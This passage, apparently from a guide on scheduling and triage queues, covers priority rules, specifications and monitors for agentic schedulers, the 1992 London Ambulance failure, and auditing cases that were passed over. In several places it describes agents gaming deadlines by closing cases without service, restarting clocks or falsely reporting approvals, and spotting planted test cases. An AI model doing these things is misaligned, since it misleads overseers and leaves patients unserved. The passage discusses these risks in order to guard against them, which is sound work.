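At the lower load, accumulating priority looks better because it nearly halves the longest wait and adds only one service time to the wait of the most urgent patients. At a load of 0.99, if each service takes ten minutes, the most urgent patients wait more than nine hours under accumulating priority, compared with 15 minutes under static priority. The least urgent wait 27 hours instead of about 50, because accumulating priority spreads the delay across all classes.

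Above full capacity, waits grow for as long as the overload lasts. In the clinic at a load of 1.05, with the rates of six and one, the wait at the front of the routine line grows by about 90 minutes a day and the urgent wait by 15. After four weeks, an urgent patient would wait about seven hours longer than at the start, while under static priority she would still wait 14 minutes.

Oz and colleagues therefore recommend a mixed rule. It divides the rates of the two upper classes by the spare capacity, 1 − ρ, so at a load of 0.99 those rates become 300 and 200 while the lowest class stays at 1. The upper classes still share delay, but the lowest class hardly competes with them. In one simulation, all three queues grew as the researchers raised the load from 0.7 to 0.999. When they then switched to static priority, only the lowest queue stayed long.

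Kleinrock and Finkelstein support the opposite approach. They looked for the rates that minimise total cost when the cost to each class rises faster than its average wait. If the cost rises with the square of the wait and counts four times as heavily for urgent patients, the best rule keeps the urgent wait at a quarter of the routine one at every load above 0.75, so urgent waits also grow without limit as the clinic fills up. The mathematics is right, but the assumption about cost is wrong for a heart attack, where most of the harm happens in the first hours. It could be reasonable for two classes of patients whose conditions worsen slowly, such as those waiting for hip and knee operations.

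The case for static priority also depends on accurate sorting, because an emergency misclassified into the lowest class waits as long as the rest of that class. Given the waits in the table, accumulating priority would give the most urgent patients a shorter average wait than static priority would if more than about 28% of them were put in the lowest class by mistake. Most real errors are less severe, since nurses who under-triage a patient usually miss by one level. But a service that switches to static priority in a crisis should assign some staff to recheck the people at the bottom of the list.

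### Saying who decides in an overload

No queue rule can meet every deadline if there is too much work. A scheduler can test for this in advance. For every period h from now, it checks whether

work due within h ≤ capacity available within h.

If the inequality fails for any h, someone will miss a deadline regardless of the order. This test is more useful than estimating the load because, as Oz and colleagues note, it is hard to tell over a short time whether the load is just below or just above 1.

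The specification has to name the person who decides which deadlines to miss when they cannot all be met. Without that instruction, the agent will still choose, using whatever weights its designers gave it for ordinary days. The person can also call in staff or find patients somewhere else to go, which reordering the queue cannot do. Oz and colleagues argue that an affordable alternative for the lowest-priority class stops the queue from growing once the wait becomes bad enough, because patients then leave. They have private treatment in mind, which helps only those who can pay.

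### A specification for an agent

A usable specification for an agentic scheduler has five parts.

A limit on neglect starts by defining which cases count. These should include follow-ups, referrals and requests that nobody has entered in the main list yet. Each case keeps its original start time through every transfer, rebooking and change of class. "Served" has to mean that the person received the service, since an agent could otherwise meet the deadline by closing the case.

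The next step is to set a time limit for each class. The software around the agent should enforce these limits, so that a case moves up when it reaches its limit, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. The lowest class needs a limit that would be tolerable for someone placed there by mistake, which will often be shorter than the typical patient in that class requires.

The objective, the quantity that the agent tries to minimise, should contain a term for the longest waits. One possibility is

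Σ vᵢaᵢ + M × Σ vᵢ max(0, aᵢ − Dᵢ)²,

where aᵢ is the wait of case i (so far, if it is still open), Dᵢ is its deadline, vᵢ is a weight for its urgency and M sets how much lateness matters. The square makes each further minute of lateness cost more. Suppose two cases have equal weight, one already 60 minutes late and the other due in ten minutes. Another 20 minutes of waiting adds 2,800 to the late case's penalty (80² − 60²) and only 100 to the other's. An objective that merely counted missed deadlines would add nothing for the late case.

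Without such a term, engineers may also tolerate prediction errors that leave some jobs neglected. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (Mitzenmacher and Shahout, 2025) considers schedulers that first run the jobs they predict will be short. Mistaking a long job for a short one delays every job behind it, while the opposite error delays only the misjudged job. Engineers who tune the predictor to reduce the average wait will therefore worry mostly about misjudging long jobs.

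The fourth part lists the actions that the agent cannot take alone. Closing a case without service or downgrading it should require both contact with the person and approval from a member of staff. This is another safety property, since a single closure without an approval in the log proves a breach. While approval is pending, the case must keep its place and its clock must keep running, so that the person is not forgotten. Upgrades can go through at once, but a supervisor should review them if the top class grows too large, to guard against priority inflation.

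The last part is a declared overload state, with a test that triggers it, a named person who decides, and a default if that person doesn't answer.

### A night at a dispatch desk

Imagine a police control room with three cars. Each call occupies a car for 45 minutes on average, so the desk can deal with four calls an hour. Its specification might read:

| Part | Rule at this desk |
|---|---|
| Cases that count | Every call, from the moment someone answers it until an officer reaches the caller or the caller no longer wants help |
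| Deadlines | Immediate: 10 minutes. Prompt: 60 minutes. Routine: 4 hours |
| Ceiling | After 3 hours, a routine call goes ahead of prompt calls but not immediate ones |
| Objective | Weighted waits plus the penalty for lateness, with weights of 20, 4 and 1 |
| Restricted actions | Closing or downgrading a call requires contact with the caller and a supervisor's approval |
| Overload | The duty inspector decides; after five minutes without an answer, the default order applies |

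At 19:00, a man reports shouting in the flat next door and adds that it has stopped. The agent logs a noise complaint and classes it as routine. For three hours, newer and more urgent calls go first. At 21:30 the agent rings the man back, gets no reply and proposes to close the call. The supervisor cannot approve this, because nobody has spoken to the caller. At 22:00 the call reaches its three-hour limit, and the next free car goes there. The officers may find a quiet flat or an injured woman. The desk had no way to tell which, and a better rule for ordering the queue would not have changed that.

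At 22:30 a concert ends, and within ten minutes six prompt calls come in, all due by 23:40. The three cars can deal with fewer than five calls in that time, even if no immediate call arrives. The test fails, so the agent declares an overload and alerts the inspector. She borrows two cars from the next district, suspends the routine deadline until 01:00 and has a colleague ring every routine caller to ask whether anything has changed. She also reserves one car visit every two hours for the oldest routine call. The suspension changes which calls the officers take first, but the log and the figures still include every missed deadline.

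If the inspector doesn't answer, the default is static priority with the same reserved visit, which is a crude rule but one that somebody chose openly.

### Objections to hard deadlines

England's eight-minute ambulance target is a reason for caution because it led some staff to alter times and categories. Unlike that target, the proposed limit covers every case instead of a percentage, and its penalty keeps growing after the deadline, which removes the reason to abandon late cases. Anyone who can change a call's class or start time can still make a late case look punctual, so the specification restricts those changes.

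Surgeons objected that England's 18-week standard could push urgent patients back to make room for long waiters, and a ceiling on waiting time can do the same. Suppose the clinic, at a load of 0.9, moved routine patients to the front of the queue after four hours. If none of them then waited longer than that, their average wait would fall by about 25 minutes. Routine patients bring twice as much work as urgent ones, so by the conservation law each minute cut from their average wait adds two minutes to the urgent average. The average urgent wait would rise by about 50 minutes, from 13 minutes to more than an hour. At a load of 0.95, it would rise to several hours. The dispatch desk avoids this by always putting immediate calls first, but a long run of them can then keep a routine caller waiting past any limit. A designer has to choose between enforcing the limit and always putting the most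 urgent cases first, and the choice should depend on how often cases in the lowest class turn out to be emergencies.

Some will call it dishonest to promise a deadline that the service cannot keep in an overload. A more careful rule is that within T, each person either receives the service or has a named member of staff review the case:

for every case c: G(arrives(c) → F≤T(c) (served(c) or reviewed(c))).

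A service can usually keep a promise to review each case, even when it is short of cars or doctors, because a review takes a few minutes. This promise is weaker than the original deadline, and a hospital could satisfy it by having a supervisor click through 200 cases in an hour. Reviewers therefore need a limit on their workload, and the service should still report separately whether it met the original deadline.

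The limits are partly arbitrary, since those for the least urgent patients range from two to 24 hours across triage systems. But a hospital that picks four hours can measure how often patients wait longer, check what happened to them and change the limit if it was wrong.

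## Monitoring the queue while it runs

A deadline in a specification protects people only if someone notices when a case passes it. Managers therefore need measurements of the people still waiting, in time to act on them.

### Six measurements

| Measurement | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest open case | One person stuck at the bottom of the list | Everyone just behind that person, and anyone no longer on the list |
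| Open waits by class and group | A group that waits longer than others of the same urgency | Groups that nobody records, or that are too small to compare |
| Share of open cases past their deadline | A growing backlog | How late each case is |
| Exits without contact | Cases closed or diverted before anyone spoke to the person | People who gave up before anyone logged them |
| Downgrades | Cases moved to a looser deadline | Cases ranked too low from the start |
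| Repeat calls | People who are getting worse, or whose case the list wrongly shows as finished | People too ill or discouraged to ring again |

Suppose the dispatch desk has 12 open routine calls. Eleven callers have waited half an hour on average, and one has waited six hours. The age of the oldest case shows that a caller is past the four-hour limit for this class, which the mean open wait of 58 minutes hides. But if the agent closes that call without sending help, the oldest age, the mean wait and the share past the deadline all improve. A manager needs to see exits and downgrades next to the waits to tell whether the figures improved because callers got help or because the agent closed or downgraded their calls.

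Comparing groups only within a class can also mislead. If the score puts most callers with poor English in the routine class, they may wait no longer than other routine callers but still wait far longer, on average, than callers with good English. The desk should compare groups both within each class and across all classes.

Repeat calls are useful because they come from the person waiting, and the agent cannot edit them. In the Seattle trespass case, software that linked the tenant's later calls to the cleared call could have alerted a supervisor hours before the tenant learned that nobody was coming.

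### Survival curves for waits

A survival curve combines completed waits with open ones, and shows what share of people are still waiting after each length of time.

Suppose ten people joined a clinic's list at various times in the past eight weeks. The clinic has seen five of them, after one, one, two, two and four weeks. The other five have waited three, five, six, eight and eight weeks so far. For each waiting time at which the clinic saw somebody, the usual method, Kaplan-Meier, calculates what share of the people who had waited at least that long were not seen at that point. It then multiplies the shares together.

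| Weeks waited | People who had waited that long | Seen at that point | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 80% × 6/8 = 60% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 60% × 4/5 = 48% |

The person who has waited three weeks counts in the first two rows but not in the last, because nobody knows yet what will happen in her fourth week. The median wait on this curve is four weeks, twice the median of the completed waits. The curve is flat after week four because the clinic has seen nobody who had waited longer, and a long flat stretch at the end of a curve is a warning sign that the people who have waited longest are being neglected.

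People who leave the list need to be counted separately. Suppose the clinic had removed the three-week patient from its list without seeing her. The Kaplan-Meier method would count her as someone who might still be seen, and would estimate that 52% of people are seen within four weeks. A competing-risks method counts removal as a separate outcome. It estimates that at four weeks 50% have been seen, 10% have been removed and 40% are still waiting.

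*Selection Bias in Reporting of Median Waiting Times in Organ Transplantation* (Schwab, Elmer and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of calculating the median wait, using data on 3,643 people who joined Swiss transplant lists between 2018 and 2023. Among those who received a kidney, the median wait was 1.34 years. For everyone on the kidney list, the Kaplan-Meier median was 2.93 years and the competing-risks median was 3.10. Most of the improvement came from including people who were still waiting. The choice between the two survival methods mattered more for livers, where more people died or left the list, and Kaplan-Meier gave a median 12% too short.

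*Self-reporting and screening* (2018) notes that when patients go home from an emergency department without telling anyone, staff discover it only when they call the patient's name. Until then, the patient is still recorded as waiting, and afterwards nobody can say when they left. An hourly text message asking patients whether they are still there would let staff find out sooner, and might also identify someone who has got worse.

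### Checking reported waits against the workload

All these measurements depend on honest records, and queueing theory offers a way to test them. By Kleinrock's conservation law, the average waits in the one-doctor clinic, weighted by load, add up to the same total in any order of service. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, gives that total as

ρR / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the total load and R is the average time left on the consultation in progress when a patient arrives. For the clinic this is 0.9 × 9 / 0.1, or 81 minutes. An inspector can calculate it from arrivals and consultation lengths without looking at a single reported wait.

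Suppose the clinic's agent reports an average wait of 12.9 minutes for urgent patients and 60 for routine ones. The total is 0.3 × 12.9 + 0.6 × 60, or about 40 minutes, so half of the expected waiting is missing. The agent may have closed cases and left them out of the average, or restarted their clocks. But the formula also rests on assumptions, and there are several ordinary reasons for a gap:

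- **The load is wrong.** At a true load of 0.85 instead of 0.9, the total would be only 48 minutes. Near full capacity, a small error in the load can explain most of the gap.
- **The period is too short.** In a single week, chance alone could easily push the total to half of 81 or well above it. Over a year, it would usually come within about 10%.
- **Arrivals are not random and steady.** Appointments spread patients out and lower the total, while bursts raise it. *Mean Waiting Times in Discrete-Time Priority Queues with Geometrically Distributed Idle Periods* (2026) derives a version of the law in which the total depends on the arrival pattern.
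- **The scheduler knows which cases are quick.** According to Urtzi Ayesta, the versions of the law for class averages cover rules that do not use this knowledge. An agent that picks the short consultations within each class can lower the total honestly.
- **There is more than one doctor.** The formula no longer applies and would overstate the total.
- **The doctor takes breaks while people wait.** This raises the total, so it cannot explain a figure of 40, but it could hide missing cases by cancelling out part of the gap.

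An inspector with the full log can avoid most of these problems. *On Kleinrock's Theorem* gives an exact version for a finite list of cases. It multiplies each person's wait by the length of their consultation and adds up the results. If there is one doctor, who never idles while someone waits, this sum is the same whatever order patients are seen in. The inspector can take a day that began and ended with an empty waiting room, simulate it in arrival order and compare the two sums. They should match exactly, even if the scheduler favoured quick cases. Patients who left unseen have no consultation length, so the inspector has to count them separately.

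The exact version can fail with two doctors. Suppose three patients arrive together and need one, one and two hours of treatment. If the two short cases go first, the long one waits an hour and the sum is two. If a short case and the long one go first, the other short case waits an hour and the sum is one.

Little's law states that, for any number of doctors, the average number of people waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) shows that this holds exactly over any finite period, for each class separately and in any order of service. Routine patients arrive at the clinic at 3.6 an hour, so if their average wait were really 60 minutes, the waiting room would hold an average of 3.6 of them. If a receptionist counts them at regular intervals and finds an average of 7.7, their true average wait is about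 129 minutes.

People already waiting when the count starts, or still waiting when it ends, can distort the result. *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* uses data from a call centre to show how to estimate and remove this distortion. For most services, Little's law is the better first check because it needs only a head count that the agent does not control.

None of these checks can show that the order was fair. A queue with static priorities would pass them all, even if one patient had been waiting since morning.

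### Building the monitor

The monitor starts with an append-only log, where software can add entries but cannot change or delete them. The telephone exchange, the reception desk and the online form should write each arrival to this log before the agent sees the case. Evidence that a case is finished also has to come from outside the agent, such as from the crew that reached the caller. Similarly, Ferrando (2026) argues in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that somebody approved an action is not evidence that anybody did.

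In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) place their event recorder between the agent and its tools, so even an agent whose planning has gone wrong leaves a faithful record of its actions. They tested the design in simulations, including one in which an agent arranges helicopter evacuations for casualties.

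Their evacuation rules also show how easily a monitor can miss an omission. Urgent casualties should leave within an hour, but the formula checks this only when a helicopter launches, by testing whether the casualty was reported within the past hour. If no helicopter launches, the check never runs. The monitor blocks actions that break a rule, so the formula, read literally, would even forbid a launch 61 minutes after the report and leave the casualty waiting longer.

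In a neglect monitor, each case's clock has to raise the alarm at the deadline even if nothing else has happened. The clock should count minutes. Ferrando warns that some monitors count events instead, so filtering out events that seem irrelevant makes old information look recent.

The monitor can do more about improper exits than about neglect. If the agent tries to close a call, the software can hold the action until the log shows the contact and approval that the specification requires. It should also log the attempt, because an agent that keeps trying to close old calls is a problem even if it never succeeds. But when the agent passes over a case, there is no action to block, so the monitor can only alert someone. Ferrando's design also marks a monitor as out of sync if it misses events, so that staff don't assume a lack of alerts means nothing is wrong.

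Slow drift needs a separate check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that the simple logic used for deadlines on single events cannot directly express a rate over a moving window. A control chart can track that rate. Suppose the desk gets 400 routine calls a week and usually misses the deadline for 5% of them, or 20 calls. Chance alone would rarely push the number of missed deadlines above 33, three standard deviations over the average, so a week above that line deserves an investigation. A rise to 6% could stay below the line for months, so a common additional rule raises an alarm after eight weeks in a row above the usual average.

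Backlogs carry over from one week to the next, so the desk should set its limits from its own past variation instead of relying only on the textbook formula. It should also keep the original average as the baseline, because if the software recalculates it every month, a service can get steadily worse without looking unusual.

Every alarm, like every overload, needs a named person with the authority to act on it and a time limit for responding. If that person doesn't respond in time, the alarm goes to a second person.

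### London, October 1992

The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes the failure of a dispatch system that produced more alarms than people could handle. At 07:00 on Monday 26 October 1992, the service switched the whole city to a new computer system that proposed which ambulance to send. It stopped keeping backup paper records the same day.

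The system needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. Some messages did not get through because of radio blackspots or congestion, especially when crews changed shift. Some crews pressed the wrong button, or none, and some took a different vehicle from the one the computer expected. Under the old arrangements, control room staff could correct such errors, but the new layout and procedures made that much harder.

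As calls increased during the day, the computer had the correct position and status of fewer and fewer ambulances. It sent two ambulances to the same incident, or sent a distant one when another was closer. It also returned calls that crews had already handled to the list of those needing attention. Each inconsistency generated an "exception message" for staff to resolve, and unresolved messages generated more messages. The growing lists slowed the computer, and older entries scrolled off the top of the screen, where staff could easily miss them.

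At one point, someone cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the system. The inquiry concluded that this probably increased the number of incidents with no ambulance on the way. The Independent reported that calls disappeared and that some ambulances took several hours to arrive. People rang back to ask where their ambulance was, and the average time to answer a call peaked at around ten minutes.

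The service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than its daily average for October, although managers suggested that the days had been unusually busy. Much of the extra telephone traffic came from people ringing back and from duplicate calls that staff had not recognised. Repeat calls were a clear sign of neglect, and they took up lines that new callers needed. The inquiry found that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death.

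The exception messages were the system's alarms, but they shared computers, screens and staff with the ordinary work, so the overload that produced them also delayed the response to them. The queue of messages became overloaded too, and because it had no order of priority, a message about a forgotten patient could be behind a list of minor status errors.

On 26 October, staff had instructions to keep radio voice messages to a minimum. This let more data messages through, but crews and dispatchers lost the conversations in which they would have corrected the computer's mistakes.

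The system failed again on 4 November, when a programming error used up the computer's memory shortly after two in the morning. This time, staff listened to the voice recordings of emergency calls to check that they had accounted for every one, then went back to pen and paper. It helped that the hour was quiet and that the recordings gave them a record of incoming calls that did not depend on the failed system.

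A neglect alarm should reach someone outside the dispatch queue by a separate route, and nobody should be able to clear it without dealing with the case. A senior manager should be alerted when too many alarms go unanswered.

### Alarms that people ignore

A separate route for alarms does not help if the person receiving them has stopped reading them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. For example, if clinicians accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit, they would accept about 14% at four. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders.

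The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results are some evidence against the idea in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that people gradually develop a habit of dismissing alerts. The number and repetition of alerts seem to matter more. But the study was observational, so differences between clinicians or their patients may explain some of the pattern.

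Low-priority patients already wait longer, and staff may also be more likely to dismiss alarms about them. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in an emergency department overrode 57% of medication alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. Many of those overrides may have been correct, but a neglect alarm will mostly concern patients already judged less urgent.

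Sending fewer alerts appears to help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later judged clinically insignificant. The hospital redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%, and staff accepted it better. This was only one hospital, and better acceptance does not prove that patients came to less harm.

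Neglect alarms multiply when staff are busiest. In the one-doctor clinic under static priority, a four-hour limit would trigger nearly 40 alarms a day at a load of 0.95, more than twice as many as at 0.9. To keep the number manageable, the clinic can send one alarm per case, or a single overload warning when many cases pass the limit together. If nobody acts on an alarm, the software should send it to someone else instead of repeating it to the same person.

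## Auditing the cases that were passed over

A monitor can show that a caller waited six hours before the agent closed the call, but not whether the caller needed help. If nobody saw the caller, there is no diagnosis to compare with the caller's low rank, so the rank looks correct. To find out whether it was, somebody has to look into cases the service never dealt with.

### Missing outcomes that look like correct predictions

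A service that learns outcomes only for the cases it acted on has a selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which occurs when only some patients get the definitive test. The standard example of selective labels is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned for trial. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives another example from child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes, such as foster care placement, only for the reports they investigated.

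Suppose a clinic gets 1,000 online requests a month and can see 200 patients. Half the requests come from people with long medical records and half from people with short ones, and the two groups are equally ill. The clinic's program is more likely to select people with long records. For simplicity, assume it does no better than chance within each group.

| | Long records | Thin records |
|---|---|---|
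| Requests each month | 500 | 500 |
| Truly urgent | 50 | 50 |
| Seen in the first month | 150 | 50 |
| Urgent cases found | 15 | 5 |
| Apparent share urgent, counting everyone unseen as not urgent | 3% | 1% |
| Seen in the second month, after retraining | 200 | 0 |
| Urgent cases found | 20 | 0 |

In the first month, the clinic's records contain 20 urgent patients, and the program ranked all of them high. Its recorded sensitivity is 100%, but its true sensitivity is 20%. If engineers retrain the program on these records, it will learn to rate people with long records as three times as likely to be urgent. It will then give those patients all 200 places, and the second month's records will appear to confirm its rankings.

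An engineer could instead calculate the rate among only the patients the clinic saw. That gives the correct rate of 10% in both groups (15 of 150 and 5 of 50). By the second month this no longer works, because the clinic has seen nobody with a thin record. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selection bias often fail here, even if the record contains everything the decision-makers knew.

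Records often omit something that influenced which cases were selected. A triage nurse, for example, can see that a patient is grey and sweating without writing it down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then give only a range for a program's performance. The paper's method for getting a single figure requires that nothing outside the record influenced selection and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected. An auditor can satisfy both conditions by picking some cases at random.

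De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest an easier remedy: filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this method in simulations modelled on a child abuse hotline. Models trained on outcomes alone performed worse when only the investigated reports had outcomes. Models that combined outcomes with expert agreement performed best, except in the method's known failure mode. The method would be risky for triage because nurses can consistently agree with one another while all missing the same kind of patient.

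### How far the loop can run

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves what happens when a system keeps learning from its own decisions. In its model, one police officer covers two areas. Each day she visits one of them, chosen at random in proportion to the incidents logged there so far, and logs a new incident if she finds one. If she would find crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, in the long run she spends all her time in B. If the two areas have equal crime, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, so the system never learns that they are the same.

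Reports from residents reduce the effect, because people can call the police wherever the officer is. If reports carry half the weight in the data, the researchers' formula gives area A 46% of the visits, close to the 48% that would match its share of crime. Area A gets 38% if reports carry a tenth of the weight, and 9% if they carry a hundredth. The formula assumes that residents of both areas are equally willing to report crime.

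In triage, repeat calls and later hospital admissions are the closest equivalent to residents' reports, because they can occur regardless of what the scheduler decided. A service that retrains its software should give them at least some weight and mark unseen cases as unknown rather than not urgent.

### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct way to audit passed-over cases is to pick low-ranked ones at random and find out what was wrong with each person. The auditor should draw the sample from the intake log rather than the agent's list, so it includes cases the agent closed, diverted or downgraded. A clinician who doesn't know the rank then contacts or examines each person and judges how urgent the case was when it came in. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* supports this kind of close review, because existing records alone can't show whether a difference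 between groups is real or comes from biased labels.

Suppose clinicians review a sample of 300 low-ranked cases and find none urgent. If 1% of all low-ranked cases were urgent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, if n reviews find no urgent cases, the miss rate is below about 3/n at the same confidence level, so showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600 reviews. If the reviewers find missed cases, they need a larger sample to establish the same limit.

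| Missed cases found | Reviews needed for a rate below 1% | Reviews needed for a rate below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 600 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 950 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 1,260 |

A rate below 1% may still be too high. The one-doctor clinic classes about 87 patients a day as routine, so 1% would mean more than 300 missed emergencies a year. But 300 reviews are enough to expose fairly ordinary sorting errors. When the clinic's nurse caught nine in ten urgent patients, one in 67 of the patients she classed as routine was urgent, so a sample of 300 would contain four or five of them on average.

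At 20 minutes each, 300 reviews take 100 hours of a clinician's time. Checking groups separately takes longer. If one low-ranked patient in ten speaks poor English, the sample will contain about 30 of them, and finding no missed cases among those 30 only rules out a miss rate above roughly 10%. Checking five groups as thoroughly as the full sample would take 1,500 reviews.

Reviewers also miss some urgent cases. If they recognise only four in five, 300 reviews that find none put the upper confidence limit on the share of passed-over cases that were urgent at 1.25% instead of 1%. A sample from the intake log also can't include anyone who gave up before being logged.

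A same-day review of passed-over cases can still get a patient seen, but by a month later she may already have come to harm. Same-day review also gives engineers outcomes for people the scheduler would have passed over, which the clinic's second month of data lacked.

### Planting test cases

Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags to check whether screeners notice them. An auditor can similarly enter invented patients into a triage system, after clinicians have agreed how urgent each one is, and follow them from intake to exit. The auditor can then test a rare emergency 50 times in a month. The method also tests the whole chain, including cases like Dennis Ashfold's in the simulated clinic, where the crucial fact arrived in a second call.

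The auditor has to write convincing test cases and withdraw each one before it diverts a vehicle or a doctor from a real person. The harder problem is that the results cover only the failures the auditor thought of.

Planted test cases may also make an agent look better at finding missed cases than it is. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They found 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% when the same mammograms had gone through ordinary screening. But specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 98% to 67%. This is probably because people look harder when they expect to find something. A program that scores each case separately would not react this way, but an agent that can see the whole list might. It might also notice that an invented patient has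 no past appointments. Test cases should therefore be rare and come with full histories.

### Changing one detail, and replaying the day

Paired records that differ in one detail, as in the UT Southwestern study, take less work to test because the auditor only has to run both versions of each case through a copy of the scheduler. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, adding a history of frequent visits moves 40 patients down and 20 up. If the detail had no consistent effect, a split at least that uneven would occur in just over 1% of such tests.

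Language models can give different answers for the same record, so the auditor should also run some pairs of identical records to measure how much of the change in ranking is noise. The method can't find a patient who ranks low because of a fact missing from both versions of the record. The auditor also needs a working copy of the scheduler, which a vendor may not want to hand over.

Auditors can replay past arrivals under a simpler rule, such as arrival order or static priority with a ceiling, to measure how much delay the agent's ordering added or saved. They use a month of recorded arrival times and consultation lengths to calculate when each person would have seen the doctor under that rule, then compare the result with the actual wait. In Jabalpur, comparison with a fixed rule showed that the agent had lengthened waits for every class. Auditors can then review the cases of the people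 who lost the most time, which finds harm faster than random sampling but doesn't give an overall miss rate.

A replay needs little more than a good log and a few days of an analyst's time. Its weakness is that it assumes cases would have been the same in another order. A patient who got sicker while waiting has a long recorded consultation, and the replay will wrongly use the same length when it moves her two hours earlier. For patients who left, or whose cases the agent closed, the auditor has to guess a consultation length and should try both short and long ones. A staggered introduction of the software, like that of Chicago's gunshot microphones, avoids these assumptions, but a hospital has to plan it before switching the software on.

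### Following people after they leave the queue

Records of deaths, hospital admissions and repeat calls can reveal missed emergencies that no reviewer sampled. The auditor matches every low-ranked case to these records over a fixed period, such as 30 days, then compares people just below the cutoff between two classes with people just above it. The two groups are about equally ill but wait very different lengths of time, so if those below the cutoff have clearly worse outcomes, the wait is a likely cause. Simple comparisons between ranks are not much use, because people whom the score ranked low should have fewer bad outcomes anyway.

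Linking records takes little work per case once the auditor has permission to use them, though getting permission can take months. Many harms never appear in the linked records. The liver patient who could not work by the second year on the list had not died and may not have been admitted to hospital. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that earlier help would have prevented it, as the Phoenix investigators found.

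Breast screening has some of the best examples, because researchers can count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used software to score 13,896 past examinations from 1, the least suspicious, to 10. Radiologists had found three cancers at screening among the 3,049 examinations with the lowest score. Another 23 women in that group had interval cancers.

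The software gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40% of interval cancers. The sample had an unusually high share of cancers, so these figures are not rates for ordinary screening, and some of the interval cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram. Even so, the gap gives some idea of how much selective labels can inflate measured performance.

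*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* applied a similar check to 257,671 Danish mammograms and counted women as healthy only if they went 24 months without a cancer diagnosis. By this standard, the first radiologist caught 63.7% of cancers, and two radiologists together caught 73.9%. The researchers had to leave out another 14,337 mammograms, about 5% of the total.

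### The Swedish mammography trial

Both of those studies looked back at old images. The Swedish MASAI trial tested triage software in live screening, randomly assigning women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software in the AI arm sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and all others to one, and gave the radiologists decision support. Women whom it ranked low therefore lost the second reading they would otherwise have had. If that omission did harm, the AI arm should have more interval cancers.

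The early results could not settle this because they counted only cancers found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a ratio of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026), covered about 106,000 women.

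| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the software prevented interval cancers, but much better evidence that it did not cause a large increase, which is what the trial was designed to check. That result is important because the system gave most women less of the radiologists' time.

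The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant but easy to misread, because most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers that radiologists found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), the share would still have risen to 78%. Some of the extra cancers might have caused no symptoms for years.

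The trial also shows how large an audit based on rare outcomes has to be. At these rates, researchers would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. An emergency department would get results sooner, because a missed heart attack or stroke usually becomes obvious within days instead of two years. It could randomly assign shifts to the agent or to the old rule, and count how many patients end up in intensive care or die within a week. It should report these counts by rank, because a fall among other patients could hide a rise among low-ranked ones.

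### What European law requires

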